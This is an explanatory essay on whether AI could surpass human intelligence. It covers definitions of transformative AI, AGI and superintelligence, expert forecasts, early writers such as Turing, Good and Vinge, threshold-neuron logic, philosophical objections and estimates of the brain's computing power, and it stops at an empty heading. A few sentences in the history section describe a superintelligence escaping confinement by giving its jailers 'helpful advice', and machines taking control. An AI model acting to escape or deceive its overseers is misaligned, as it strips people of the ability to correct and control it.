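# Whether AI could surpass human intelligence within decades, and whether humans could coexist with a superintelligence

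## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would be much better than the best humans at almost every kind of mental work. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the middle of the twentieth century, but few other people paid much attention until the 2020s, when AI systems began to write software and prove new theorems. By September 2026 the subject was ordinary news. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), for example, covered a warning from a former researcher at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

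### Four claims

Behind such warnings stands a chain of argument with four links.

1. Machines can in principle do whatever brains do, since a brain is itself a physical machine.
2. AI will match people within years or decades.
3. AI will not stop at the human level.
4. Humans will then share the world with minds more capable than their own, and may or may not be able to live alongside them.

People tend to accept or reject the whole chain of claims at once, which makes it hard to see where they disagree. The claim about what is possible in principle is a question for physics and the philosophy of mind, and test scores can't settle it. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. If he is right, there is little reason to ask when AI will surpass human intelligence.

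Others accept that AI could in principle surpass human intelligence but dispute the timing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and thought the danger might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. Karnofsky (2016) quoted the remark in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He granted that it could be right about some forms of AI, but said he had not found a systematic argument for so long a delay.

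The claim that AI will not stop at the human level assumes that nothing makes that level a ceiling. One objection is that "level" is the wrong word. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, argues that intelligence does not lie on a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have the mental capacities that suit their own lives, and more of one capacity need not bring more of another. On this view, fluent language is no evidence of social skill or scientific creativity. The objection applies to loose talk of machines getting "smarter", but it is weaker against a definition based on performance. An AI that beat the best people at physics, law, engineering and persuasion would count as superintelligent whether or not those abilities had a common source. The objection still gives a reason to doubt forecasts, because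 progress on some tasks may be a poor guide to progress on the rest.

Whether humans could coexist with a superintelligence is a separate question from whether one will arrive soon, and the answer depends partly on what people choose to do. Someone can expect superintelligence soon without worrying about it, or find the prospect alarming even though they think it unlikely.

Doubts about the earlier steps also compound. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a reader is 95% sure machines can do what brains do, gives a 70% chance that in that case AI matches people by 2060, and, if it does, an 80% chance that it then goes well beyond them. The chance of all three is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 53%. A person can therefore find every step likely and the conclusion only slightly more likely than not.

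### Transformative, human-level and superintelligent

Three terms recur in this debate, and writers often slide from one to another.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky introduced the term at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to describe AI by its effects, avoiding arguments over whether a machine thinks as a human does. The comparison leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet by passing any one of three tests. The first is that AI could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to cause a change of that size. The second is that AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. The third is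 that a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives an equally large change.

Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar. Karnofsky meant the comparison literally, and counted only two such transitions in roughly the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

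*Human-level AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do it. *Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both are stricter standards than transformative AI, as Karnofsky pointed out. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might greatly speed up technological progress while being very bad at running a school.

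Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked some participants when unaided AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reports median answers of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a difference of 69 years.

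The gap is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every job. The review's explanation is that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as ability, but AI Impacts asked in both cases about machines that "could be built", which is a matter of ability. Much of the difference probably arises because "task" brings to mind something with a clear end, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon's or head teacher's whole year of work. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pooled the two sets of answers and found that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A date for "AGI" is therefore not very informative without a definition.

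Some forecasters prefer narrower milestones that a company could tell it had reached. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the *superhuman AI researcher* milestone, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. An AI could pass this test without being able to do most other jobs. They expect the milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The difference in definition explains only part of the gap between 2027 and the 2023 survey's 2047, because the survey's respondents were different people answering three years earlier.

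### Early statements of the idea

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society* (Turing, 1951). He thought machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first careful definition of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), describing it as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough" to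 explain how to control it. Nearly all of the later debate about safety concerns that condition.

Good also addressed the objection that there is no point in building a machine with human intelligence when human reproduction produces brains more cheaply. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost. An earlier writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, though the paper adds that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

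Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took a darker view of the idea and gave it a timetable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030. He said it could come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind.

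The same essay distinguishes a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which differs in quality. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. The distinction matters for the claim that AI will not stop at the human level, because greater speed is easier to believe in than a difference in quality. Vinge thought speed alone would defeat confinement, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, over years of its own time, find "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

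Most writers now use the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes human beings at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". This is usefully looser than Good's definition, which required the machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Under Good's definition, a single exception would disqualify it. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition whether or not it was conscious.

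### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest public AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People increasingly run them as agents, which carry out a long series of steps by themselves and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November, for example, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

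Gains in more ordinary work have been steadier. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports how experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Models improved across many kinds of work at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This is some evidence against the worry that abilities advance separately, but the study covered only tasks a language model can attempt in text, which leaves out much of working life.

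AI still falls short of the best human researchers. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, do not expect a superhuman AI researcher until 2027. On their account, a company in late 2026 would still do better with the world's best human researchers, working without AI, than with AI researchers alone. Experts also disagree about whether AI's skill at reasoning will carry over from mathematics and programming to other fields, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One reason for doubt is that a computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether an experiment was worth running.

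AI's usefulness in everyday work is also hard to judge from headline test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists features of real software work that the usual test tasks lack, including incomplete information, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, surveyed people about their own use of AI, and the median participant reported that it had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR asked about value because speed gains overstate AI's usefulness. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard much faster than usual but have little need for it.

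By the definitions above, AI in December 2026 is superhuman at some tasks but not human-level overall, because it does not yet match humans at "virtually all" tasks.

### Two senses of "coexist"

Coexisting with a superintelligence could mean simply continuing to exist, as chimpanzees do alongside humans. Some chimpanzees live quite well in protected forests, but people set the forests' boundaries and can change them, and the chimpanzees have no way to object. Vinge had this sort of relation in mind when he remarked that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

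Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and suggested thinking about the different ways people treat animals. Good had raised the possibility that the human race would become "redundant", and contrasted this with the hope that the machine would help humanity survive indefinitely. Both could happen, because people whom nobody needs can survive for a long time if whoever holds power has no other use for the land.

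In the more demanding sense, coexistence means that humans survive, live securely and have some say over the future. People are secure if their safety does not depend on a superintelligence continuing to tolerate them. They have a say if their decisions still change what happens, even when the machines would have decided differently. If machines kept everyone healthy and amused but powerless, humans would survive without coexisting in this sense. An optimist who expects a superintelligence to keep humans around, much as humans keep nature reserves, and a pessimist who denies that coexistence is possible may be picturing the same future but using different senses of the word.

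## Whether brains and transistors follow the same logic

The claim that machines can in principle do whatever brains do rests partly on a comparison between nerve cells and switches. A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. At any moment it either "fires", sending out a pulse, or stays silent. In the early 1940s the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts noticed that "this neuron is firing" is therefore like a statement in logic, which is either true or false. If so, a network of neurons can carry out logical operations, and so can anything else whose parts switch on and off in the right way.

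### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) made five simplifying assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when pulses reach a fixed number of its synapses within a short period. The only significant delay is at the synapses. A pulse at any inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The structure of the network never changes.

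Textbooks now use a slightly more general version, which gives each input a number called a weight. An active input counts as 1 and a silent one as 0. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ. Different numbers turn the same unit into different logical operations:

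- **AND** (fire only if both inputs are active): weights 1 and 1, threshold 2.
- **OR** (fire if at least one input is active): weights 1 and 1, threshold 1.
- **NOT** (fire only if the single input is silent): weight −1, threshold 0. A silent input gives a sum of 0, which reaches the threshold, and an active one gives −1, which does not.

The 1943 unit could not compute NOT by itself, because its threshold was always above zero and so it could not fire without an active input. Adding an input that is always on solves the problem.

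A single unit cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, whatever its weights. Suppose some weights did work. The unit must stay silent when both inputs are silent, so θ must be greater than 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive. The unit would therefore also fire when both inputs are active, but XOR requires it to stay silent in that case.

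Two layers solve the problem. In the first layer, an OR unit and an AND unit both receive the two inputs. In the second, an output unit with threshold 1 weights the OR unit by 1 and the AND unit by −1.

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | silent |

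Modern AI systems use many layers of units descended from this unit. The newer units have graded outputs instead of being either on or off, and training sets their weights.

### Transistors and NAND gates

A transistor in a digital chip works as a switch. A voltage on one of its terminals lets current flow between the other two, and without that voltage the current stops.

Two transistors and a resistor can form a NAND gate, short for "not and", a circuit whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The resistor connects the output wire to the power supply, and the two transistors sit one after the other on the path from the output wire to ground. If both inputs are 1, both transistors conduct and connect the output to ground, which counts as 0. If either input is 0, the path is broken and the supply keeps the output at 1.

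NAND gates are enough to build every other logical operation. Feeding the same signal into both inputs gives NOT. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND. Putting a NOT on each input of a NAND gives OR. These three operations can implement any table that lists which combinations of inputs should produce a 1. Each such combination gets an AND gate that outputs 1 only for that combination, with NOTs on the inputs that should be 0. ORs then combine the outputs of the AND gates.

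A single threshold unit with weights −1 and −1 and a threshold of −1 is also a NAND gate. It fires unless both inputs are active, which lowers the sum to −2. Any circuit of NAND gates can therefore be converted into a network of threshold units, and vice versa.

The recipe can be impractical. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A better design counts the active inputs and compares the total with the threshold, which takes only about 10,000 NAND gates for a unit of the 1943 kind. The same function can be infeasible or easy to compute depending on the method used, and much of the argument about imitating brains depends on this difference.

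Memory needs loops. Two NAND gates that feed into each other can store one bit, and McCulloch and Pitts described activity that keeps circulating around a ring of neurons. They also remarked that a network that can read and write a tape could compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, which follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape.

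### What the equivalence proves

Given enough parts and time, networks of threshold units and transistor circuits can compute the same things. This is a theorem about two idealised machines.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change with use, for example in learning. They showed only that an imaginary network with fixed parts could behave the same way. They did not claim that this explained how real brains work, writing that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

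The theorem also doesn't identify the brain's algorithm. As McCulloch and Pitts pointed out, an unlimited number of different networks could produce any given behaviour, so watching what an organism does will not reveal which one it has. Similarly, two calculators with quite different circuits can give identical answers.

The theorem also puts no limit on the computing resources required. The universal approximation theorem, a later result about neural networks, has a similar limitation. It states that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that this guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

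### The case for substrate independence

Moving from idealised neurons to minds requires *substrate independence*, the further claim that a mental process depends on the pattern of computation and not on the material that carries it out. Turing put this informally in 1952 when he said it is of no interest that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge", a remark that appears in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

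Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, puts it more bluntly. Brains are just big neural networks, he says, and "There's no reason a neural network can't do anything a brain can do." *Mind or AI* (Shahzad, 2025), a newspaper column, quotes Hinton without saying when or where he said this, and disagrees with him. Shahzad objects that a child can recognise cats after seeing a few, while an artificial network needs a great many examples and understands nothing. The objection fairly describes a difference in how the two learn, but it does not show that a brain can do something a neural network cannot, which is what Hinton denies.

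Hinton's remark is a conclusion, though, and it needs an argument. People have offered several.

The oldest argument appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure with unlimited paper and time. The thesis has held up very well, but it covers all of human thought only if all thought amounts to a mechanical procedure, which is the point in dispute.

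A stronger argument starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Because quantum effects are hard for ordinary computers, Deutsch's universal machine was a quantum computer. Landgrebe and Smith set out the resulting argument in three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
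3. A universal computer can simulate any such system as precisely as anyone likes, so nothing in principle prevents it from simulating a brain.

They reject the argument, although they are strict materialists who think the mind is entirely physical. They point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also say the simulation would need the brain's exact equations and starting state, which means measuring something like 10²⁶ interacting particles along with their surroundings. This is impossible today and may always be.

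That is a strong objection to building AI by copying a brain particle by particle, but no AI company works that way. Landgrebe and Smith also accept the main point, since they do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had the equations. A simulation would not need perfect precision either. Brains tolerate random noise in their own cells, so errors smaller than that noise should not affect how well the simulation thinks.

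Landgrebe and Smith's separate argument against machines that learn from data rests on *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough reveals the average over all possible cases. A gambler's wealth is not ergodic if each round multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many gamblers grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a typical gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in this sense, so a model trained on past behaviour is not guaranteed to work in new situations.

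Landgrebe and Smith are right that nothing guarantees the future will resemble what a machine learned from, but people have no such guarantee either. Children also learn from a limited past and face a future that differs from it, yet they can still grow up competent. The argument therefore needs another reason why brains can cope with novelty and trained machines cannot. Saying that the brain is a complex system does not explain this difference. Landgrebe and Smith also attribute many high test scores to models having seen the answers in training. This has happened, but it cannot explain how AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

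The philosopher David Chalmers offered a different argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every pattern of incoming signals just as the neuron did, at the same speed. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals the original would have sent, so the rest of the brain and the muscles carry on as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. Your behaviour never changes, and you can still do algebra, tell jokes and argue.

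Chalmers was mainly interested in whether you would still be conscious. As an argument about ability, the thought experiment requires only one premise, that a chip can reproduce everything a neuron does that affects other cells, including slow changes such as strengthening a synapse or growing a new one. This premise can be tested because it is about neurons.

Another argument comes from history. Many nineteenth-century scientists thought that living things ran on something beyond ordinary chemistry. The physicist Lord Kelvin held that life's power over matter lay "infinitely beyond" scientific inquiry. Biochemists have since explained much of what puzzled him. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Kelvin and predicts that intelligence will be explained too. This precedent is better evidence that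 scientists will eventually understand the brain than that engineers will soon be able to match it.

### Real neurons are richer than the 1943 model

How hard it would be to make Chalmers's chip depends partly on how complicated a neuron is. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tried to measure this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. Nobody can record every input and output of a living neuron, so they used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type with long branches, from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial networks of increasing depth to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire.

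Accurately imitating one biological neuron took an artificial network with five to eight layers. In most of the networks this meant about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine. Beniaguev had expected to need only three or four layers. Much of the complexity came from one kind of receptor on the neuron's branches, the NMDA receptor. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer could match the simulated neuron.

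The result depends heavily on the type of network used to imitate the neuron, so it doesn't show that a neuron is 1,000 times as complicated as an artificial one. London also warned against that conclusion. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with a network designed to resemble a neuron, with internal memories that fade over tens of milliseconds. They kept the earlier team's standard of success, which requires a model to compare a millisecond in which the simulated neuron fired with one in which it did not, and to rate the first as more likely to contain a pulse 99.1% of the time.

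The earlier network needed about 10 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, to reach this standard. The new design needed about 53,000, and a version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000. The simulated neuron was the same in each case, so most of the original 10 million parameters were needed only because the network's design suited the task poorly.

Real human neurons may well be harder to imitate. Both teams compared one model with another, and living cells probably do things that the simulation omits. Human neurons also seem to be more complex than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that artificial networks of a given depth imitate models of human neurons less accurately than they imitate models of the corresponding rat neurons.

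Experiments on human tissue have also found a direct exception to the 1943 rules. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, studied slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They injected current into the dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, and found a new type of pulse. An ordinary nerve pulse is the same size however strong the input that triggers it. These dendritic pulses were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank as it grew stronger. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell body fire, while smaller and larger currents did not.

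XOR requires a response that falls when the input gets too strong. Gidon and colleagues built a computer model of a neuron with this response and gave it two groups of 25 synapses. Either group alone produced a large pulse in the dendrite, but both together produced a much smaller one. The model dendrite was computing XOR, which takes three threshold units.

The team recorded the unusual pulses in living human tissue but showed XOR only in the model, a distinction that news reports often miss. The XOR also occurred in the dendrite, and in their account of the whole neuron, the cell body acts as an OR gate. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) have since found in simulations that the whole neuron's output can follow XOR, but only if the input pulses arrive at scattered times rather than all at once.

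If a dendrite can do the work of three simple units, and a whole neuron the work of hundreds, then counting neurons badly understates how much computing a brain does, and so how much a machine would need to imitate it. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015), the neuroscientist Gerald Loeb complained that futurologists had been counting how many transistors it takes to equal the number of neurons in a brain, while neuroscientists kept discovering that each neuron does far more than a transistor.

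Needing a larger network to imitate a neuron does not make imitation impossible. For that, the neuron would have to do something that no network of any size could reproduce, and nobody has found such a thing. In the study by Beniaguev and colleagues, an ordinary computer imitated a complicated neuron with high accuracy. Engineers have also built the XOR dendrite in hardware. *Single organic electrochemical neuron capable of anticoincidence detection* describes an artificial neuron in which a special transistor acts as the dendrite, because its current rises and then falls as the input increases. Loeb accepted that the work might eventually lead to something like human intelligence, and argued only that nobody could foresee how long it would take.

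Loeb's argument also assumes that a machine has to copy neurons to match what they do. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues against this with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by a method very unlike his. The AI systems of 2026 use units much closer to the 1943 neuron than to anything in Gidon's slices, and these have been enough for research mathematics. Some other human ability may depend on the finer details of neurons, but nobody has identified one that does.

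### Objections about what machines can do

The most famous objection of this kind comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. For a system F, he constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it would have proved a falsehood. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

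The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), used this to argue that minds are not machines. Any computer that proves theorems corresponds to some formal system F. A human mathematician can see that the sentence G for F is true, but the computer cannot prove it. Since this works for every computer, Lucas concluded that no computer is equivalent to a human mind. Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) and suggested that the brain goes beyond computation through quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Few neuroscientists accept this. If Penrose were right, though, Deutsch's principle would be false and Chalmers's chip might be impossible.

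The argument's weak point is that Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a computer running F can prove that conditional statement too. The human adds confidence that F is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for that confidence when the system is simple, but a system that described a mathematician's whole brain would be far too long for anyone to see by inspection that it contained no contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this difficulty in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so it is doubtful that they could vouch for their own consistency.

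Even if Lucas were right, the implications for superintelligence would be unclear. A machine that could never prove its own Gödel sentence might still be better than every mathematician at all the problems mathematicians work on.

Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, objected in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence depends on having a body and a life among other people. A good driver brakes without consulting rules, and nobody could write down all the background knowledge that lets a guest at a party tell which remarks matter. AI programmers at the time were trying to write such rules, and Dreyfus was largely right that they would fail.

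Modern AI systems learn from examples rather than from rules someone has written down. They pick up many patterns that people follow but can't state. This weakens Dreyfus's argument but doesn't refute it, because some kinds of understanding might still need a body. Whether they do is now an empirical question. Language models can do a great deal of skilled work without bodies, and where a body does help, engineers can connect AI to a robot. The lack of a body is more likely to delay machines in physical work than to put a general limit on their thinking.

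In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thinking is computation but deny that anyone could build a thinking machine by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of human behaviour in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do noticeably better than chance at choosing behaviour that a human might show in a given situation.

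Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof that even this task is "intractable". They show that anyone who could solve it could also tell whether some short program predicts a set of yes-or-no labels perfectly or every short program does little better than a coin toss, a problem known to be hard. Computer scientists know of no method for such problems that remains fast enough to be practical as the problems grow, and most believe none exists. The paper concludes that a human-like mind is possible in principle but out of reach in practice, and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

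Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the data as records of human behaviour, but their proof lets the data follow almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a code that scrambles its input. So they proved only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves.

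Guerzhoy also points out that the same impossibility proof would apply to sorting images into bright and dark ones, which is trivially easy, so the proof must contain an error. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody has proved that either. The only way to find out how far training will go is to try it.

The theorem also does not rule out superintelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues ask whether a machine could learn to behave like a human, and a machine could fail badly at that and still be superintelligent. Many of the strongest results in AI come from systems that practise tasks with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or completing a proof, and this kind of practice does not require imitating anyone.

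### Objections about understanding and consciousness

John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is probably the best-known argument against machine intelligence. Searle, a philosopher, imagines sitting in a room and receiving questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses an English rulebook to look up which Chinese symbols to send back. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker is answering, but Searle still does not understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

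The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that he could use only one of them to explain himself in English. The argument has continued for more than forty years.

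Searle's Chinese room argument does not bear on whether machines can match human abilities, because it starts by assuming that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker. If the room answered chemistry questions as well as the best chemists, its advice on making a drug or a poison would work equally well whether or not anything in the room understood chemistry. Searle also thought that a brain is a machine, and that another machine with the same causal powers could think too, but he denied that a program alone could provide those powers.

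Chalmers imagined a surgeon replacing your neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job, and asked what would happen to your experience of bright red. It might vanish suddenly when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that a single cell could matter so much. If it faded gradually instead, at some stage you would see only a dull pink while sincerely insisting that the colour was as vivid as ever, because the chips would leave your behaviour unchanged. Chalmers thought it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concluded that the silicon brain would probably be conscious.

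Searle considered a similar case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and thought that consciousness might shrink away while the body went on talking as before. No behavioural test could show which of them is right, since the silicon brain would behave the same in either case. The answer matters a great deal for how people ought to treat such a machine, but it doesn't affect what the machine could do.

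## How a brain's computing compares with a machine's

Even if transistors can do whatever neurons do, a machine that took a century over each thought could not compete with a person. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point in a 2017 essay that calls superhuman AI a myth. Comparing brains with machines therefore requires estimating how much computing a brain does and how much a machine can do in the same time.

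Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second.

### Counting the brain's operations

Most estimates of the brain's computing power multiply the number of synapses by the average number of pulses each one receives per second, and then by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one pulse. Carlsmith (2020) worked through this calculation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* after consulting more than 30 experts.

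| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Pulses per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per pulse | 1 | 100 |
| **Operations per second** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

Multiplying roughly 100 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each gives the number of synapses. Neurons fire less often on average than several older estimates assumed, which used a rate of more than 100 times a second that some neurons can reach. Carlsmith cites one study's calculation that neurons averaging even 1.8 pulses a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

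A pulse might need only one operation, because its main effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can reproduce by adding a number to a running total. The high figure of 100 allows for complications, such as how the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires and how its synapses change with learning. Carlsmith's allowance for firing covers about the same range as the table, and on several common models learning would roughly double the total, so neither changes the estimate much at this level of precision.

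Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

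An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but Moravec's figure falls comfortably within Carlsmith's range. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Moravec's figure depends on his choice to scale up from the retina by volume. He estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling up by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by 1,000 instead of 100,000, giving 10¹².

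Other methods give much higher numbers. Beniaguev and colleagues used a 10-million-parameter network to imitate one neuron. If every neuron needed such a network, with two operations per parameter every millisecond, the brain would need about 2×10²¹ FLOP/s. With a later 8,000-parameter network, it would need about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Physics puts a rough upper limit on how much computing a brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than a limit of this kind allows, though the argument isn't conclusive.

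All these figures depend on an immature science. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

### Chips, data centres and a human upbringing

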